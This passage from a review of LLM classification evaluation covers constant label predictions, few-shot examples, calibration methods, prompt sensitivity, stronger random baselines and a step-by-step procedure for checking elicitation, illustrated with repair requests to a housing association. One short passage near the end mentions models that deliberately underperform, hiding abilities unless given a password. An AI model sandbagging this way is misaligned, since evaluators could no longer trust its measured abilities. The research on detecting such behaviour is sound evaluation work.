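| Qwen 2.5 14B | Fuller prompt | 35 of 49 | 7 of 98 | 29% |

Without examples, Llama and gpt-oss-20b made constant or nearly constant predictions. This was hard to see from accuracy, because the three models scored between 63 and 67 percent and always answering "literal" would have scored 66.7 percent. Adding examples ended the constant predictions in both models, but Llama went from favouring "literal" to strongly favouring "idiomatic", and its accuracy fell from 64.6 to 54.4 percent with the first set of examples. It also went from finding no idioms to finding most of them, so the drop in accuracy alone is a misleading measure of the examples' effect.

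Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that examples mainly shift the threshold at which a model answers "idiomatic". In the label log-odds, that would change the bias *b* but not the evidence *e*(*x*). With the first set of examples, however, Qwen found 24 idiomatic sentences, up from 6, while its false alarms fell from 11 to 2. Lowering the threshold on the same scores could find more idiomatic sentences, but it could not reduce false alarms. The examples must also have changed how the model ranked the sentences, perhaps by making clear what the category meant.

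The fuller prompt improved Llama in a similar way: Llama found as many idiomatic sentences as before and wrongly labelled 18 fewer sentences as idiomatic. With the best prompts, gpt-oss-20b reached 84 percent accuracy and Qwen reached 86 percent, making them about as accurate as a small Turkish model that Karakaş and Şimşek had trained on labelled sentences.

### Where examples help

Other studies found gains from adding examples. Pecher and colleagues, for instance, got their steadiest results from prompts with examples. In *Team Unibuc*, Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu (2025) asked models which emotions a short text expressed. Six examples raised the macro F1 of Qwen2.5-14B from 0.63 to 0.70. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.69 with six examples and 0.77 with 600.

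These scores come from only 116 texts, so chance may account for part of the gain from six examples. A prompt with 600 examples is also closer to a small training set than to the handful of examples that evaluators normally use. Marchitan and colleagues report that, despite the gains, their models predicted fear too often and joy too rarely.

Most of these results fit the pattern that examples help when the instruction doesn't make clear what the classes mean or how to answer. The Turkish category is technical, and emotions have no sharp boundaries. In both cases the models scored poorly without examples and improved with them. News topics and court outcomes are easier to understand from their names, and most models were already right about 85 to 96 percent of the time without examples, so adding examples could raise their accuracy only a little but could lower it a lot.

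That explains small gains, but not a loss of 26 points. An evaluator also can't use the pattern to predict which models will score worse, since Gemini Flash Lite and Llama 3.3 70B started at similar levels on the same articles and moved in opposite directions. An evaluator therefore has to run the model both with and without examples, and compare the predicted-label shares as well as the scores.

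### Reasoning and larger models

A model that reasons before it answers might depend less on the prompt, because it can work out the task and correct a first impression, but the evidence from these studies is thin and mixed. MedGemma favoured one tissue type less strongly once its prompt allowed reasoning, but the same change also allowed it to choose an answer. Asking for reasoning did not help with classifying emotions. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.63 with and without a request to think step by step, and Gemini with six examples fell from 0.69 to 0.63 when it had to explore several lines of thought. Marchitan and colleagues suspect that explicit reasoning suits the task badly, because the labels record readers' impressions and the models often argued plausibly for a different emotion.

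These were requests for reasoning in the prompt, which is different from using a model trained to reason at length. gpt-oss-20b, which is such a model, labelled 96 percent of the Turkish sentences as literal when given no examples. Karakaş and Şimşek do not report how much reasoning they allowed it. Ovcharov switched off the models' reasoning modes, as did Farajidizaji and Raina, so the 26-point loss and the ignored instructions occurred with those models at less than their full ability.

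Most of the evidence on both remedies comes from small models with public weights. Pecher and colleagues tested base and tuned pairs with 3 to 13 billion parameters, Guo and Yuan tested pairs with 8 billion, and the Turkish study tested models with 8 to 21 billion. The main exceptions are the legal study, which included models of up to 675 billion parameters, and the news and emotion studies, which included a few commercial models that were inexpensive versions at release. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

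More capable models may still have related failures. In the peptide study, the far more recent GPT-6.1 Sol missed one class entirely. But that result concerns one rare class in a difficult scientific task and does not show how the model would respond to a reworded prompt or different examples. Repeating the legal study's comparison on Qwen 3 235B and Nemotron Super 3 with reasoning switched on would be a cheap first test, since the original experiment with all seven models cost about $31.

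## Whether subtracting the label bias repairs the predictions

If a constant prediction comes from label bias alone, an evaluator should be able to repair it by estimating the bias and subtracting it. Calibration methods do this. For two labels, each method picks a reference value *c* and computes

$$\text{corrected log-odds}(x) = \log\frac{P(\text{positive}\mid x)}{P(\text{negative}\mid x)} - c$$

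The label is "positive" if the result is above zero, so subtracting *c* has the same effect as moving the threshold from zero to *c*. (In statistics, "calibration" usually means something else, namely making a model's stated confidence match how often it is right.)

Suppose two favourable reviews have log-odds of 4.1 and 3.6 for "positive", and two hostile ones have 2.2 and 1.9, so the model labels all four "positive". Subtracting 2.8 leaves 1.3, 0.8, −0.6 and −0.9, which makes all four labels right. Subtracting 1.0 leaves all four log-odds positive, so no label changes. Subtracting any value between 2.2 and 3.6 would work, so the estimate of the bias can be rough, but it has to capture most of the bias. If a hostile review had higher log-odds than a favourable one, no single value could make all four labels right, because subtracting the same number from every review's log-odds doesn't change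 their order.

### Where the reference value comes from

Contextual calibration estimates the bias from an input without content. Zhao and colleagues, who traced GPT-3's instability to three biases, proposed it in the same study. It works as follows:

1. Keep the whole prompt, including any examples, but put "N/A" where the input belongs.
2. Record the probability of each label word.
3. Repeat this with "[MASK]" and with an empty input, and average the three results.
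4. For each real input, divide the label probabilities by these averages and choose the label with the highest result.

Dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting their logarithms, so for two labels the reference is

$$c = \log\frac{P(\text{positive}\mid \text{N/A})}{P(\text{negative}\mid \text{N/A})}$$

with the averaged probabilities in place of those for "N/A" alone. After two examples, one favourable and one hostile, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8 percent for "N/A". That is a reference of 0.48, so a review needs a probability above 61.8 percent to count as positive.

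The PMI score (short for pointwise mutual information) comes from the work on surface form competition by Holtzman, West and colleagues. It compares a label's probability after the full prompt with its probability after a short phrase *d* that only sets the scene, such as the words just before the answer:

$$\text{PMI}(y) = \log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid d)}$$

The model chooses the label with the highest score, and *c* is the log-odds after *d*.

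Fei, Hou and colleagues designed domain-context calibration to remove domain-label bias as well. The method fills the input slot with random words from the task's own texts, as many as an average text contains. It does this 20 times and averages the results.

All three methods assume that the model has no good reason to prefer a label for the dummy input. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) shows that this assumption can fail when an input has two parts. On QNLI, a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both slots, the two parts match, and this made Google's PaLM 2 more likely to answer yes. The reference then includes the model's response to the dummy text as well as its label bias. Random words also gave a poor reference on this task.

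Batch calibration avoids dummy inputs. It takes the average over the *M* real inputs in a test batch, without using their correct labels:

$$c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log\frac{P(\text{positive}\mid x_i)}{P(\text{negative}\mid x_i)}$$

This needs no extra model runs, and an evaluator can update the average as more inputs arrive. The average for the four reviews is 2.95, which gives four correct labels.

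Zhou and colleagues' formula averages logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. For two labels, this gives the mean log-odds. Guo and Yuan apply the method in the same way. Zhou and colleagues also describe their correction as dividing by an average probability, which is a slightly different calculation. Averaging the probabilities of the four reviews first and then taking the log-odds would give 2.61, which also works.

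The two averages can give different labels when the classes are uneven. If a batch contains three favourable reviews with log-odds of 4.1, 3.6 and 3.1, and one hostile review with 1.9, the mean log-odds is 3.175, so batch calibration labels the third favourable review "negative". Averaging the probabilities and converting the result back to log-odds gives 2.86, which labels all four reviews correctly, but only because of the particular numbers in this example. If every review in a batch were favourable, both methods would still label some "negative", because some reviews must score below the average unless all score the same.

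*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) has the model supply its own inputs. After reading the examples, the model writes 100 new texts in the same style and classifies them, and its average label probabilities serve as the reference. The paper gives the general rule for correcting a model that ranks inputs well but uses the labels in the wrong proportions:

$$q(y\mid x) \propto \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,P(y\mid x)$$

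Here *p*(*y*) is the model's average probability for label *y*, and *q*(*y*) is the share of inputs whose true label is *y*. The true shares are usually unknown, so the method sets them equal to one another, as the older methods do implicitly.

### Large gains in older models

With no examples in the prompt, contextual calibration raised the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 43.9 to 73.9 percent on news topics and from 22.0 to 59.7 percent on the 14 topics of DBPedia. On film reviews with eight examples, where the model already scored 95.6 percent, accuracy hardly changed. On news topics, the method came close to the best correction of its kind that Zhao and colleagues could find with labelled data.

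How much calibration improves accuracy depends on the dummy input. For a smaller GPT-3 given one film review as an example, accuracy was 66.5 percent before calibration. It rose to 69.1 percent when the dummy input was "the", to 74.2 with "N/A", and to 79.4 with "the man".

*Generative Calibration* explains why such a simple correction can work so well. GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, classified film reviews using prompts with four examples, whose labels varied in mixture and order. The average AUC was typically above 0.95 regardless of the examples, but F1 hardly reached 0.8. The model ranked the reviews in nearly the right order, but its threshold for separating the labels was wrong. Across 12 tasks and 12 models, the paper's calibration method raised macro F1 by up to 27 points.

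Calibration has helped less with prompt sensitivity. *Beyond the Next Token* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 prompts without examples on each of seven datasets. With three different dummy inputs, calibration raised the average accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B from 56.5 percent to between 58.5 and 62.2 percent. The standard deviation between prompts was 10.2 points before calibration and between 9.0 and 14.9 points afterward. If each wording only added its own bias, subtracting that bias should have made the prompts' accuracies more similar. Either the dummy inputs gave poor estimates of the bias, or the wordings also changed how well the model ranked the texts.

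Zhao and colleagues found that calibration narrowed the differences between 15 prompt formats for classifying film reviews. Those prompts contained examples, which may have made the ranking more uniform even before calibration.

### Models stuck on one label

Guo and Yuan tested calibration on constant predictions, using 86 conditions, including the 45 stuck ones described earlier. They counted a condition as repaired if calibration brought each label's share of the predictions back to between 20 and 80 percent.

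Contextual calibration repaired 16 of the 45 broken conditions and broke 2 of the 41 healthy ones. Domain-context calibration also repaired 16, nearly all the same ones. PMI repaired 4 and broke 5. Batch calibration repaired all 45. Batch calibration is the same threshold shift that restored accuracy in 36 of the 45, and accuracy reached at least 89 percent in 25 of those 36.

The 45 out of 45 result is weak evidence for a bias that does not depend on the input, though Guo and Yuan treat it as the distinctive sign of one. Subtracting the average from almost any set of numbers leaves a good share of them on each side of zero, even if the numbers have nothing to do with the reviews. The 36 conditions in which subtraction restored accuracy are better evidence for such a bias.

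The low figure for PMI might have been higher with Holtzman and colleagues' original score, which uses a neutral phrase as the reference. Guo and Yuan instead used the log-odds for the same review without examples. Subtracting those removes the model's bias, but also whatever the model could already tell about the review.

Of the 45 stuck conditions, 26 came from diffusion models, which few people use as classifiers. Contextual calibration repaired 6 of those 26, but 10 of the 19 from the other two models, Llama-3 and Qwen3.5.

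Guo and Yuan also worked out when contextual calibration fails. They divided the log-odds for the dummy inputs by the average log-odds for real ones. In the example with four reviews, this ratio is 0.95 for a reference of 2.8 and 0.34 for a reference of 1.0. Among the 38 most severe cases, where at least 95 percent of predictions had the same label, calibration repaired none of the 18 with a ratio below 0.55 but four of the five with a ratio of 0.8 or more.

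With "circle" and "square", for instance, the ratio was 0.95 in Llama-3, and calibration lowered the share of "circle" predictions from 100 to 49 percent. In LLaDA-Base, the ratio was 0.69, and the share stayed at 100 percent after calibration.

The gap between the methods is wider with four labels. On news topics, batch calibration ended 824 of 894 constant predictions, while contextual calibration ended only 49. These counts again measure the spread of the labels, not their accuracy.

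A correction to the scored probabilities may also fail to change what the model writes. Guo and Yuan built the contextual correction into the steps the three diffusion models use to fill in their answers, and it cleanly repaired only 4 of 96 conditions, though many of the 96 were not stuck. In one healthy condition, it cut the share of "safe" answers from 59.5 to 22.5 percent. In another, the share of answers containing neither label rose from 1 to 23 percent.

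### After eight identical labels

Liu argues that calibration cannot fully undo the effect of examples that all have the same label. The evidence comes from one small model, Pythia-1B, on three tasks where it had scored zero. Contextual calibration raised its accuracy to 60 percent on the animal task and 100 percent on arithmetic, but accuracy on negation stayed at zero.

Calibration may have recovered all the accuracy that the model lost on the animals when its examples had identical labels. Liu counts the missing 40 points as an effect that calibration cannot remove, but that is the distance to a perfect score. With balanced examples, the same model scored 56 percent in Liu's main results and up to about 80 percent in other runs. The result on negation is better evidence for Liu's view, if the model could do that task with balanced examples.

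Liu scores only one class in the main tasks, so a correction large enough to make the model always answer "dog" would look like a complete repair. If Liu scored arithmetic the same way, the perfect arithmetic score could also come from overcorrection.

### Adding examples instead

An evaluator can also try to remove a bias by adding examples to the prompt. Pecher and colleagues compared adding two examples per class with contextual calibration, using an empty input as the reference for calibration. They conclude that examples work as well as calibration, and that the two probably fix the same problem because combining them adds little. The table shows accuracy under probability scoring for some of the minimal prompts, with the standard deviation across ten prompts.

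| Model | Task | Unchanged | Calibration | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | Film reviews | 84.8 ± 4.0 | 83.4 ± 4.4 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 95.0 ± 0.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | Exam questions | 51.2 ± 20.7 | 52.0 ± 19.9 | 66.7 ± 2.4 | 67.0 ± 2.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, base | News topics | 60.5 ± 7.6 | 45.9 ± 7.9 | 76.8 ± 1.3 | 76.8 ± 1.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, base | Film reviews | 82.6 ± 5.1 | 83.3 ± 4.7 | 56.6 ± 11.6 | 57.9 ± 12.4 |

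In the first three rows, examples improved accuracy far more than calibration did. On exam questions, calibration left accuracy almost unchanged, while examples added 15 points and made the ten prompts perform almost equally well. The two methods can hardly be fixing the same problem in these rows. The examples must have supplied something that subtracting the label bias cannot, perhaps the answer format that some of these prompts lacked.

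Adding examples is not a reliable fix, as the last row shows. Four labelled film reviews lowered the accuracy of the base LLaMA-3.2 by 26 points, and calibrating afterwards recovered hardly any of the loss. Either calibrating with the empty input underestimated the new bias, as it did in many of Guo and Yuan's conditions, or the examples made the model worse at ranking the test inputs. The AUC would distinguish these explanations, but Pecher and colleagues do not report it.

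### Reading the answer from somewhere else

Two methods from 2025 don't rely on subtraction, and change what the evaluator measures instead. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*, start from the fact that the log-odds reflect only one direction in the model's last hidden state, which depends on the two label words. The classes may differ more clearly along another direction. Their method, Hidden Calibration, has three steps:

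1. Run the prompt on some labelled texts (16 per class in the main experiments) and record the last hidden state for each.
2. Average the hidden states of each class to get its centroid.
3. Give each new text the label of the nearest centroid.

Across ten datasets and six models, this method improved macro F1 by a relative 20 percent or so over the strongest competing method. In a separate test with OPT-2.7B, it outperformed the competing methods even with one labelled text per class.

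Hidden Calibration is a probe on the last hidden state, so it has the same weakness of learning from labelled data. It would still be useful for testing the nine stuck conditions in which Guo and Yuan found no usable information in the log-odds. If the centroids separated favourable from hostile reviews, the information would have reached the last layer and been lost only when the two label words were compared.

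Qian and colleagues measure label probabilities later in the answer, because the next word depends heavily on how the prompt ends and may be a word such as "a" or "very" that comes before the label. In one of their illustrations, ending a prompt with "It is a" favoured "tree" and ending it with "It is an" favoured "insect". Their method adds a run of meaningless placeholder tokens after the prompt, to stand in for all the ways the answer might have begun, and reads the label probabilities at these later positions.

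For LLaMA-2-13B, this raised average accuracy from 56.5 to 68.7 percent and cut the standard deviation between prompts from 10.2 to 0.9 points. For LLaMA-2-70B, it raised accuracy by about 14 points but cut the deviation only from 9.0 to 6.0 points, even with calibration added.

Pecher and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit. On the same news dataset, LLaMA-2-13B scored 80.5 percent with placeholders in Qian and colleagues' test, but 41.5 percent in Pecher and colleagues' test with minimal prompts. Placeholders probably also caused the base LLaMA-3.2's constant predictions on film reviews.

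The choice of position may explain part of this. Qian and colleagues read the 13-billion-parameter model's answer at a single position that depends on the length of the input, whereas Pecher and colleagues describe the method as combining all the positions. The method is risky as a standard repair because it can lose 39 points when someone else applies it.

### When calibration is unavailable or misleading

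Calibration, like probability scoring, needs probabilities that many commercial services withhold, and Hidden Calibration also needs hidden states. This is one reason Pecher and colleagues prefer examples. An evaluator could try to estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times, but with log-odds of 4.1, the model answers "negative" only about once in 60 attempts, so a usable estimate would take hundreds of answers for each review.

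Batch calibration needs a batch of inputs, so a text's label can depend on which other texts are in the batch. It also works best when the classes are about equally common, as in most of the tests above. In a set of messages where 2 percent are dangerous, it would flag far too many harmless ones. With a little labelled data, an evaluator can adjust the strength of the correction. Zhou and colleagues add one parameter for this and report slight further gains.

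In the nine conditions where batch calibration did not restore accuracy, it replaced constant predictions with balanced but nearly random ones. That change alone raises macro F1 on a balanced test set, even though the model is no better at the task.

### Consequences for the three explanations

When batch calibration restores accuracy, the model's log-odds already held enough information to classify the inputs, and the label bias caused the errors. Guo and Yuan's prompts never named the task, yet the log-odds still ranked the inputs well in 36 of 45 stuck conditions. This counts against the idea that a model has too little information about the inputs when the prompt lacks an instruction. An instruction might still have helped by reducing the bias.

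Subtraction removes bias from either the label words or the examples, so a successful repair does not show which one caused it. Contextual calibration cannot separate the two, because it measures the reference with the examples still in the prompt. A better test would measure the reference with a prompt containing only "Answer:". If subtracting that reference restored accuracy, the examples could not be the main cause of the bias.

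The failures of contextual calibration are hard to explain on either view. The prompt still contains the label words and the examples when the input is "N/A", so this dummy input should reveal nearly all of the bias. In 18 of the 38 most severe cases, it revealed less than 55 percent of it. Domain-label bias could account for the rest, but calibrating with random words from the task's texts repaired no more conditions than calibrating with "N/A" did. *Generative Calibration* suggests a simpler explanation, that models rarely see strings like "N/A" as inputs in training and may respond to them unusually. The same may be true of random words, which are not normal text either. Testing the same conditions with ordinary sentences that express no opinion would show whether the unusual dummy inputs cause the failures.

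## What an evaluator should do before concluding that a model cannot do a task

A constant prediction is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because label bias can hide that ability. Answers that vary from review to review but are right only half the time are stronger evidence, because they show that the model is responding to something other than the difference between the classes. Researchers who investigated constant predictions often found that the model could do the task. In 36 of Guo and Yuan's 45 stuck conditions, moving the threshold was enough to restore accuracy. An evaluator should therefore treat a constant prediction as failed elicitation until further checks suggest that the model lacks the ability.

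The share of 36 in 45 can't be used as a probability for other tasks, because researchers usually study constant predictions on tasks that small models are known to handle, such as classifying film reviews. If a model gives constant predictions on a harder task, it may well be unable to do it.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes a similar position in its guidelines for testing AI agents (METR, 2024). METR calls a failure "spurious" if it is easy to fix and unrelated to the model's underlying ability, and "real" if it has no obvious fix. Signs of a spurious failure include trouble with simple formatting and repeated errors that mostly go in the same direction. Constant predictions fit the second sign because every wrong label is the same. METR describes these guidelines as informed guesses and has not confirmed the categories by experiment.

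One of METR's remedies for spurious failures, counting the failed run as a success, doesn't suit classification. It would give every constant prediction a perfect score, so the evaluator has to fix the prompt and run the model again.

The argument against tuning prompts before judging a model is that users will run into the same failure. Someone who writes one reasonable prompt and gets "positive" every time has a classifier that doesn't work, even if another wording would have worked. Published scores may already overstate how well a model does with a typical prompt. In *State of What Art*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested four older OpenAI models with a benchmark's original instructions and many paraphrases of them. In 72.5 percent of cases, the model scored higher with the original instruction than its estimated average across paraphrases. If evaluators tune their prompts further,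 the gap between test scores and performance in use will grow.

This objection is sound, but it concerns the results people typically get, not what the model can do. If one prompt works on fresh data, the model can sort these texts, though people who write their own prompts may still get poor results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which is guidance from nine countries and the European Union, makes the same distinction. It warns that a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do, and it asks evaluators who want to measure typical performance to test under conditions close to actual use. An evaluator has to decide which claim to test before choosing the prompts.

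### The procedure

For the claim that a model cannot do a task, the evaluator should take these steps:

1. Set aside labelled inputs for a final test, and use only the rest for the steps before it.
2. Calculate what a constant prediction and random guessing would score.
3. Count how often the model gives each label under each prompt, with parse failures as a separate category.
4. Read raw outputs from every true class, and try a few inputs with obvious answers.
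5. If label probabilities are available, compute the AUC of the log-odds and try calibration.
6. Run prompts without examples and with equally many examples per class, in several random orders.
7. Try at least ten wordings that name the task and its labels.
8. Score the chosen prompt once on the test inputs, and report how many prompts came before it.

Steps 2 and 3, like reading the outputs, need no new model runs, so all three come before any rewording. They often show which later steps are worth the effort.

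### Repair requests with a macro F1 of 0.33

Suppose a housing association wants a model to label repair requests "urgent" or "routine". Staff have labelled 300 requests, 150 of each kind. The evaluator keeps 200 for the final test and works with the other 100, also evenly split. The first prompt, which contains no examples, gets a macro F1 of 0.33.

On balanced data with two classes, a constant prediction has a macro-F1 of 0.333 and random guessing scores about 0.5, so a model that scores near 0.333 is probably not guessing at random. But a model that mostly fails to answer can get the same score, and so can one that uses both labels equally often and is right a third of the time, perhaps because it has confused them. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by counting how often the model gives each label and how often it gives none. Here the model answered "routine" 96 times and never answered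 "urgent", and its outputs for four examples, two from each class, contained no label, so its accuracy was 48 percent.

The evaluator should then read the outputs, because a parser can assign the same label to different answers. In this case the model did write "routine" and nothing else. The evaluator should also read the four outputs without a label, since parse failures are rarely spread evenly across classes. When Sinhal and colleagues asked MedGemma for nine probabilities and prohibited reasoning, about 7.6 percent of the answers were unusable. Nearly all of these were lists of nine zeros, and they were concentrated in the two tissue types with the least visible texture. Dropping these answers would leave too few images of those types in the test set.

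As another quick check, an evaluator can give the model ten invented requests with obvious answers. If the model labels a gas leak "routine", the error is unlikely to be due to the difficulty of the task. METR likewise treats a low success rate on fairly easy tasks as a possible sign of poor elicitation.

The association's model provides its label probabilities, and the AUC of the log-odds is 0.86. With 50 requests of each class, log-odds unrelated to the requests would usually give an AUC between 0.38 and 0.62. The model can therefore distinguish urgent requests from routine ones, even with the prompt that made it answer "routine" every time. Subtracting the average log-odds raises accuracy to 78 percent.

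This step would not be possible with many commercial models, and asking the model how confident it is may not replace it. In Sinhal and colleagues' study, MedGemma's stated confidence in a single answer had an AUC of 0.4975 for separating right answers from wrong ones, which is no better than chance. The probabilities at the first meaningful word of the answer separated them better than anything the model stated.

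The evaluator should next try other prompts, both with and without examples, because either kind can cause the failure. The examples should include each class equally often, and their order should vary so that each label comes last about half the time. The evaluator should send each request to the model separately. If several requests share a prompt, the model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues, and a run of "routine" answers could make it more likely to give that answer again. The table gives the results on the 100 requests.

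| Prompt | "Urgent" | "Routine" | No label | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, no examples | 0 | 96 | 4 | 48% | 0.33 |
| Best of ten wordings, no examples | 22 | 78 | 0 | 68% | 0.65 |
| Same wording, eight balanced examples | 47 | 53 | 0 | 87% | 0.87 |

With the best wording and no examples, the model still predicts "routine" too often. Half of the requests are urgent, but it labels only 22 as urgent. Adding examples to the prompt nearly removes this bias. With the last prompt, the model correctly labels 84 percent of the 200 requests kept for the test. The model can therefore do the task, and its first score of 0.33 was low because of the prompt.

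### Why at least ten wordings

If a share *f* of all reasonable wordings would work, the chance that ten random ones all fail is (1 − *f*)¹⁰. That is 3 percent when three wordings in ten work, but 35 percent when only one in ten does. After ten failures, an evaluator can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that no more than about a quarter of wordings work. Thirty failures would lower that limit to about 10 percent. Ten wordings are a reasonable minimum for a routine evaluation, but a claim that a model lacks an important ability needs more.

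The calculation assumes that the wordings are independent, so ten versions that share the same ending provide less evidence than ten independent ones. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An earlier study's prompts ended in a space, a fault that changing the instruction ten times would not have revealed. Llama models usually attach a space to the start of the next word, so a text that ends in a separate space is normally followed by a number. "The capital of France is" led to "Paris", while the same words with a space at the end led to a distance in kilometres. Removing the space helped slightly when the prompt had no examples and more when it had them.

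Evaluators also can't rely on wordings that worked for another model. When Mizrahi and colleagues replaced "excludes" with "lacks" in instructions to write a word without a given letter, Flan-T5-large's average score fell by 28 points, while the larger Flan-T5-XL's rose by 46.

Producing many wordings of an instruction takes little work. Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase instructions and checked the results by hand. Between 84 and 90 percent were correct, and removing the bad ones barely changed how the models ranked. An evaluator should still read the paraphrases before claiming that a model cannot do a task, because a model that can do it may fail when the instruction is garbled.

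### Hidden tuning

Choosing among many prompts uses up labelled data. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that many researchers reported results as coming from a few examples when they had used many more to choose the prompt. They argued that if those extra labels were available, the fair comparison is with a model trained on all of them.

They then tested how well a researcher can choose a prompt with only five labelled examples. Nine models, including four sizes of GPT-3, completed factual statements such as "The birthplace of Dante was", with about 12 wordings for each kind of fact. One method was cross-validation, which hides each example in turn, measures how well the model predicts it from the other four, and picks the wording with the best average score.

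The chosen wordings scored 5 to 7 points below the best one. For most model sizes, cross-validation beat a randomly chosen wording only about 56 percent of the time, and it had a 27 percent chance of lowering accuracy by around 13 points. Part of the gap may be luck, because Perez and colleagues seem to have picked the best wording on the same questions they used to score it.

Whether this tuning is a fault depends on what the evaluator claims. The housing association used 100 labelled requests to find a good prompt, so it has legitimate evidence that the model can sort repair requests, but it could not say that the model needs only eight labelled examples. It should also train a small conventional classifier on the 100 requests, since the classifier might do just as well.

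### The best of many random guessers

A search over prompts also raises the score that chance alone can reach. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best of *t* prompts with the best of *t* random guessers. Let *n* be the number of inputs and *F*(*k*) the probability that one guesser gets at most *k* of them right. All *t* guessers get at most *k* right with probability *F*(*k*)ᵗ, so the best of them is expected to have an accuracy of

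$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} k\left(F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t\right)$$

On 100 balanced two-class inputs, one random guesser would score 50 percent on average, and the best of ten would score about 57.7 percent. The evaluator has to count every combination of wording and examples tried. Ten wordings run without examples, and again with examples in three orders, make 40 runs, and the best of 40 guessers would score about 61 percent.

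A single random guesser has only a 1 percent chance of getting at least 62 of 100 requests right, so such a score looks like good evidence of ability. With ten guessers, the chance that at least one scores that high is 10 percent.

Yauney and Mimno applied the baseline to six models with about 7 billion parameters, which they had compressed to make the tasks harder. They tested each model with up to 200 sets of examples on each of 16 tasks. The best set beat ordinary guessing in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those, or 22 percent, it did not beat the best of equally many guessers. The difference was much smaller in the results Mizrahi and colleagues published for two benchmarks, where models did well and were tested with only ten prompts. In those results, 3 to 6 percent of the scores above ordinary chance fell below the stronger baseline.

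The baseline assumes independent guessers, but one model may make the same mistakes under several wordings. On balanced data with two labels, every constant prediction scores exactly 50 percent, so trying more prompts that produce one doesn't raise the best score. A best score of 55 percent would then show that at least one prompt had produced varied labels, but not that those labels were any better than guesses. Yauney and Mimno cover only accuracy. For macro F1, an evaluator can simulate ten guessers a few thousand times and average the best score from each simulation.

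Ordinary chance is the right comparison for the 200 requests that the association kept back, because it scored only one prompt on them, once. The stronger baseline is useful earlier, for deciding whether a prompt is worth testing on those requests. Yauney and Mimno tried to predict from one set of inputs whether the best prompt would beat chance on a second set. Beating the stronger baseline was a more dependable sign of success than beating the ordinary one. But predictions based on the ordinary baseline were correct slightly more often overall, 82 percent of the time against 79 percent, because most prompts did beat chance.

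Readers can use the stronger baseline only if they know how many prompts the researchers tried. Yauney and Mimno checked 20 papers on prompting with examples, all from a 2023 conference. Three stated that they reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those said how many times the researchers had used the data.

### When every prompt fails

Suppose instead that all 40 runs had given nearly constant predictions, the AUC had stayed between 0.45 and 0.55, and the model had also mislabelled the obvious requests. The evaluator should then check the setup by running the same program on a different model known to handle such requests. METR recommends this kind of test with a reference model. If the second model succeeds, a fault in the program is unlikely, although the prompts may still suit one model better than the other.

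Nobody can try every prompt, so the evaluator has to decide when to stop. METR suggests stopping once the evaluator has fixed all the main causes of failure, or has fixed the top five and new kinds keep appearing. It also suggests that another team try to improve the score substantially, which is a good test for any claim of inability. The evaluator can then report, for example, that the model did no better than chance under 40 prompts, with and without balanced examples and after calibration. Readers can check this claim, which is narrower than "the model cannot do this".

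These steps assume that the model is not hiding its ability. A model that deliberately underperforms could keep giving wrong answers even with better prompts, so evaluators need different tests for it. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) compares ways of drawing out abilities that models were trained to hide unless the prompt contains a password.

### Best, average or worst prompt

Once an evaluator has scores from many prompts, which one should the report give? Mizrahi and colleagues argue that it depends on the purpose. A company that builds one fixed prompt into a product should look at the best prompt, confirmed on new data. A developer presenting a new model should report the average over paraphrases, which shows how robust the model is. For choosing a model that has to handle many different tasks, as in a general chatbot, they propose a combined score:

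$$\text{combined} = \text{best} \times \bigl(1 - (\text{best} - \text{average})\bigr)$$

The choice of instruction can change a model's score a lot. On a task that asks which of two words rhymes with a third, Falcon-7B-Instruct scored 0.74 with its best instruction and 0.17 on average, for a combined score of 0.32. Guessing between the two words would score about 0.5, so an average of 0.17 cannot come from constant predictions. With many of the instructions, the model probably gave no answer that the scoring program accepted, so the average mixes failures to answer with wrong answers. The evaluator has to report the two separately.

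The average accuracy across prompts can also be far from the accuracy of any single prompt. If half the wordings cause a constant prediction with 50 percent accuracy and the other half reach 90 percent, the average is 70. The spread between the best and worst prompt, which Sclar and colleagues recommend, would show this difference, but the spread grows with the number of prompts. Ten random guessers on 100 balanced inputs would typically range from about 42 to 58 percent, even though wording has no effect on them.

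Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, prefer to report percentiles of performance across many prompts. They take the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as what a user without that skill might get. These interpretations are plausible but untested, and a novice's prompts may not resemble random paraphrases.

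Estimating percentiles normally means running every prompt on every input. Maia Polo and colleagues reduce the cost with a method from educational testing. They run a small, balanced selection of prompts and inputs, then fit a model in which the chance of a right answer depends on how good the prompt is and how hard the input is:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

Here *θ*ᵢ is the quality of prompt *i* and *β*ⱼ is the difficulty of input *j*. The fitted model fills in the missing results. On a large set of exam questions, this gave accurate percentiles for 100 prompts with only as many evaluations as running two prompts in full, though the extreme percentiles needed more data than the median.

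The formula fits constant predictions badly. A prompt that always produces "urgent" makes every urgent request easy and every routine one hard, while a prompt that always produces "routine" does the reverse. A single difficulty for each request cannot represent both. The method might still estimate an accuracy near 50 percent for each prompt, but its estimates would not show that the predictions were constant. An evaluator who uses the method should count the predicted labels in the completed runs.

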